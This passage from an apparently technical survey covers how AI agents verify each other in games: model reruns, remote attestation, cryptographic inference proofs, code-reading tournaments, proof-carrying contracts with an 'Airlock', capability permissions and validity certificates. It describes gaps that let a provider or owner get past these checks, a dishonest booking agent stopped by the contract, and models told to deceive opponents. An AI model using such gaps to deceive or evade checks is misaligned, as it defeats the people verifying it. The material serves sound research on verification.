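| 100 runs of 10,000 tokens | 10.4 hours | $26 |

These costs are small compared with the value of many business deals, and running several copies at once would lower them further. The harder problem is reproducing exactly the run that will decide the agent's move.

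Harnesses usually pick tokens at random, using the model's probabilities. If both sides know the seed that determines the random numbers, one run can reveal the move. Otherwise, each run is only a sample. If an agent cooperates 90% of the time, a single trial run matches its actual move with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. After 100 runs, the opponent can estimate the agent's rate of cooperation to within about three percentage points, but its best guess about the next move is still wrong one time in ten.

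Even without random choices, two runs of the same model can differ. Solberg notes that rounding depends on the software, the order of additions and how many requests the processor handles together. One changed token can change everything that follows. Sable avoids this by using integer arithmetic with fixed rounding rules, so everyone who runs the model on the same input gets the same output.

The opponent also needs the whole prompt. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that hidden instructions, tool templates and hidden reasoning are part of the computation behind a commercial model's reply. An opponent that has the right parameters but the wrong prompt is running a different agent, and an instruction as short as "defect in the last round" can change the outcome. If the parameters are secret too, the opponent can't run the model on its own machine.

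Using the same model doesn't solve the problem of mutual simulation either, since two agents with equal token limits can't both run each other to the end.

### Is the certified program the one that acts?

An opponent may analyse one program and then face another. Remote attestation addresses this with special hardware:

1. When a program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
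3. The opponent checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it analysed.

The opponent must also accept only moves that come from the attested program, for example by requiring each move to be signed with a key that never leaves that program. Otherwise, the owner could attest one agent and let another one play.

Song objects that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from its physical behaviour. Attestation also works only on certain processors. A receipt signed by the provider would be weaker still, because the provider is the party the opponent wants to check.

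### Cryptographic proofs of a model's output

Cryptographic proofs don't depend on trusted hardware. Language models mostly multiply matrices, and checking a product is much easier than computing it. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, we can pick a random vector x and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which takes only three million. If C is wrong and the entries of x come from a large enough range, the two results almost certainly differ.

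Proof systems for language models extend this idea to the whole computation. The provider first commits to the parameters by publishing a short fingerprint that it can't later match to different parameters. It then commits to the intermediate results and answers random challenges about them. The provider derives the challenges from its commitments by a fixed rule, so nobody has to send them, and anyone can check the finished proof without having the parameters.

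Cryptographic proofs avoid the open question of whether every long computation has a short proof, because they guarantee less. "Proofs" of false statements can exist, but finding one should take an infeasible amount of computation.

The costs have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds for proving a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters using zkLLM, a system from 2024, plus 986 seconds for commitments. At that speed, proving a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, and Sable appeared in the same month:

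| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Speed on one processor | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Hides the parameters | Yes | No |
| Checks random choices | No | Yes |

Solberg estimates that Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and takes 50 times as long as running the model. Someone with the parameters and a suitable processor could repeat the run for about 0.13 cents. The proof helps someone without such a processor, who can check it on one ordinary processor core in 19 seconds. It isn't suitable for secret models, because about 20,000 proofs would leak the parameters.

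The owner also has to use Sable's integer version of the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version and the original agree on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text, so the certified agent may choose differently from the original. For two models from the newer Qwen3 series, the integer versions score within two points of the originals on a test of knowledge and a test of arithmetic.

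A proof's usefulness depends on which tokens it covers. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default policy proves only that one token is the model's most likely continuation of the preceding text. This could be enough for an agent that answers C or D immediately. If the agent reasons first, though, the proof doesn't show that the model wrote the reasoning. The agent's owner could write an argument for defecting and then prove that the model's most likely next token is D.

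Song's proposal covers hidden prompts and random choices, and keeps the provider's usual arithmetic, but it checks only a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers who save money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. A move in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be a single token, so this protection is too weak for the game. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also checks only part of the computation. Its proofs reveal the values along a path through the network and take only milliseconds to produce and check.

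Song's proofs don't show that a tool's output is true. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends proofs to an agent's entire transcript, including calls to tools that the provider runs. But an accurate record of what a website returned can still contain false information.

All these proofs are about runs that have already happened. To use one for prediction, the owner can run the agent on the opponent's code before the game and hand over a proof that the agent outputs C. The random seed must then come from someone else, or the owner could keep trying seeds until the agent outputs the move the owner wants. If each agent waits for the other's proof before it chooses, neither can start.

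### What happens when models read each other's strategies

A language model can also read an opponent's code and judge what it will do, without a formal proof. A 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code suggests that this is hard for ordinary programs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, reports that the top three programs ignored the code and played at random, because attempts to analyse it had failed so badly. A successor tournament in 2014 gave programs a safe way to simulate each other.

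Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models are better readers. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot. In one version they removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies. In another, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. These are some of the results:

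| Model | Original code | Strategy names removed | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, immediate answer | 49.4% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini, step-by-step reasoning | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |

The best models therefore did more than recognise famous strategies by name. They still misjudged more than one program in ten, and did worse on programs that make random choices. Newer models would probably score higher. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds, so running programs this short is easier and more reliable than reading them.

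In a second experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs themselves. Each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds, received the results and the other's code, and then wrote a new program. They did this ten times in each of ten trials. Some copies had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The copies told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to write programs with feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

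A language model can avoid the difficulty of certifying a neural network by doing its reasoning beforehand and submitting a short program that plays for it. That program can carry any of the certificates from the earlier sections, and the opponent doesn't need the model's parameters or prompt. However, the model can't reconsider its strategy during the game.

Glass used documents in ordinary English as strategies instead of code. In his game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes everything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Nine strategies played both roles against each other and against themselves, for a total of 81 decisions. A player who receives v units scores ln(1 + v).

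| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who always share | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The other four strategies, all conditional, scored between 52.9 and 56.3. The payoffs strongly favour cooperation. A dictator who shares loses 0.68 points, while the recipient gains 3.43, about five times as much. The ratio is three for the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used in the earlier sections.

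Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the first judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. Despite this high agreement, the documents don't determine every answer. When Mirror meets its copy, both "share" and "take" are consistent with its rule. Mirror cooperates because the judge tends to choose the friendlier answer, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than the strategy. DupocBot, by contrast, cooperates with its copy because a proof exists.

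The judge also carries out its own decision, so nobody can submit one strategy and follow another. Outside such a tournament, an owner could publish a cooperative document and run an agent that ignores it.

### Contracts that check each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes checking an agent's actions one at a time instead of predicting the agent as a whole. The proposal resembles proof-carrying code, but the agent supplies a proof for each action. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to use a tool. The Airlock uses the tool only if the agent proves that the action complies with a contract.

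In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip of three nights and obtain a visa. The contract has three constraints:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10.

A language model with an agreed prompt rates the hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock holds the passport and a fee of 300 euros for the agency. The agent in the example is dishonest, and this is how the session goes, leaving out the bookings for the second and third nights:

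| The agent's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected, because the hotel has no rating |
| Rate Belvedere | 5 |
| Rate Belvedere again | 5, from the record |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | 8 |
| Book Aurora for 900 euros | Booked |
| Send the passport to an address from a malicious email | Rejected, because it isn't the consulate |
| Collect the fee | Rejected, because the visa is still pending |
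| Send the passport to the consulate | Sent, and the consulate grants the visa |
| Collect the fee | The Airlock pays 300 euros |

For each request, the Airlock itself writes down what the agent has to prove. Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract, and let v be what the agent can see. Each tool comes with a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i in state s might pass through state s′. The agent must prove that for every state s of the running contract that looks like v and satisfies C:

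- D(i, s, s′) is true for at least one state s′.
- C(s′) is true for every such s′.

The first condition stops an agent from making a call that the tool's model doesn't cover, for which the second condition would be trivially true. Suppose the agent has committed 1,800 euros. It can prove that a booking for at most 200 euros is safe. For a booking of up to 260 euros, the model includes a state with total spending of 2,060 euros, so no proof exists.

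The state may change while the agent writes its proof, so the agent can prove that the action is safe after up to n of the Airlock's regular control steps. If more than n steps have passed, the Airlock rejects the request.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold at every moment while the contract is running, whatever the agent requests. They also prove that a contract has only three possible outcomes. Either it never starts because a condition is missing, the agent proves that it has reached the goal and the Airlock pays, or the Airlock terminates the contract and refunds the fee.

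These theorems don't assume anything about the agent's intentions, but they need a good deal from everything around it:

- The proof checker accepts only correct proofs, and the Airlock follows its published algorithm.
- The Airlock's own control steps start the contract in an allowed state and keep it there.
- The tool models include everything that can happen during a call, including changes from outside.
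- The records describe the world correctly, and the constraints capture what the parties want.
- The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

If a hotel charges a fee that the model leaves out, the family may pay more than 2,000 euros even if every proof is valid. The parties also use remote attestation to check the Airlock, so they still have to trust hardware. But they examine one open program once and can then use it with any agent.

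If a contract has a deadline, the constraint "the deadline has not passed" must be true throughout every tool call. The agent can't prove this for a tool that might run too long, so the tools need time bounds. The agent itself doesn't need one. If it runs out of time, the Airlock terminates the contract.

The contract leaves many choices open. If two hotels have ratings of 7 and 9 and both fit the budget, the agent may book the one rated 7 because it pays a commission. The family can rely on the limits in the contract but can't predict which hotel the agent will choose.

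### Permissions and private evidence

L3M also limits what agents can do, but mostly through permissions granted in advance. At the start of a session, it creates a digital permission, or capability, for each thing the agent may do, such as writing to a certain directory. Every operation that uses files, the network or another program needs the matching capability. If an agent writes a new tool, the tool's type lists the capabilities it requires, so a human can see what the tool might do without reading its code.

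Eisenach and colleagues prove that an agent can't give another agent more authority than it has itself, and that the programs it writes use only approved operations. The proofs don't cover every protection. For example, the build process, rather than a proof, prevents agents from forging capabilities. The guarantee for agent-written programs also doesn't limit their running time.

Permissions take less work to use than contracts because the agent doesn't have to prove anything before each action, but they are less flexible. An agent permitted to spend up to 500 euros per booking could exceed a total budget of 2,000 euros by making five bookings. A contract can limit the total and let the agent decide how to divide it.

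Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes proofs about actions that can keep some of the evidence private. The method turns a condition into a polynomial that is zero if the condition is true and positive otherwise:

| Condition | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| a = b | (a − b)² |
| P and Q | P + Q |
| P or Q | P × Q |

Suppose an agent is allowed to pay only hotels 3 and 7. If h is the number of the hotel it pays, the condition "h = 3 or h = 7" becomes (h − 3)²(h − 7)², which is zero only for these two hotels. The agent attaches a cryptographic proof that the value is zero. With a suitable proof system, the recipient can check this without learning h.

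The certificate concerns the data that the agent used, while a contract proof must cover every outcome in the tool's model. A certificate could show that a payment went to an approved hotel, but it could rule out extra fees resulting from the payment only if somebody had written those possible fees into the condition. Gabbay also warns that a valid certificate doesn't show that the condition was the right one.

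### What an opponent can rely on

The methods give an opponent different kinds of information:

| Method | Length of a run | Effects of an action | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tokens, tools, sessions and delegation | Known beforehand | Unknown | Unknown |
| Running the same model | Known after the trial run | Unknown | Known if the parameters, prompt, arithmetic and seed match |
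| Cryptographic proof of the output | Known after the run, if the proof covers the whole run | Unknown | Known for one input |
| Proof-carrying contract | Limited only by a deadline | Within the contract, if the tool models are right | Open within the contract |
| L3M | Only total spending is limited | Within the agent's permissions | Open within the permissions |
| Certificate of validity | Unknown | Meets the stated condition | Open within the condition |

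Remote attestation doesn't appear in the table because it identifies a program without predicting what the program will do. It can be combined with any of the methods.

A contract can settle an agent's choice by leaving it only one option. Ciliberto and colleagues develop their system for one agent under one contract, but two owners could use a similar system for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The contract would take effect only if both owners signed, would forbid D, and would play C for any agent that had not moved by the deadline. An owner who expects both agents to defect without a contract loses nothing by signing, and both score 2 if both sign. Neither owner has to predict the other's language model, because under the contract both agents play C whatever their models output.
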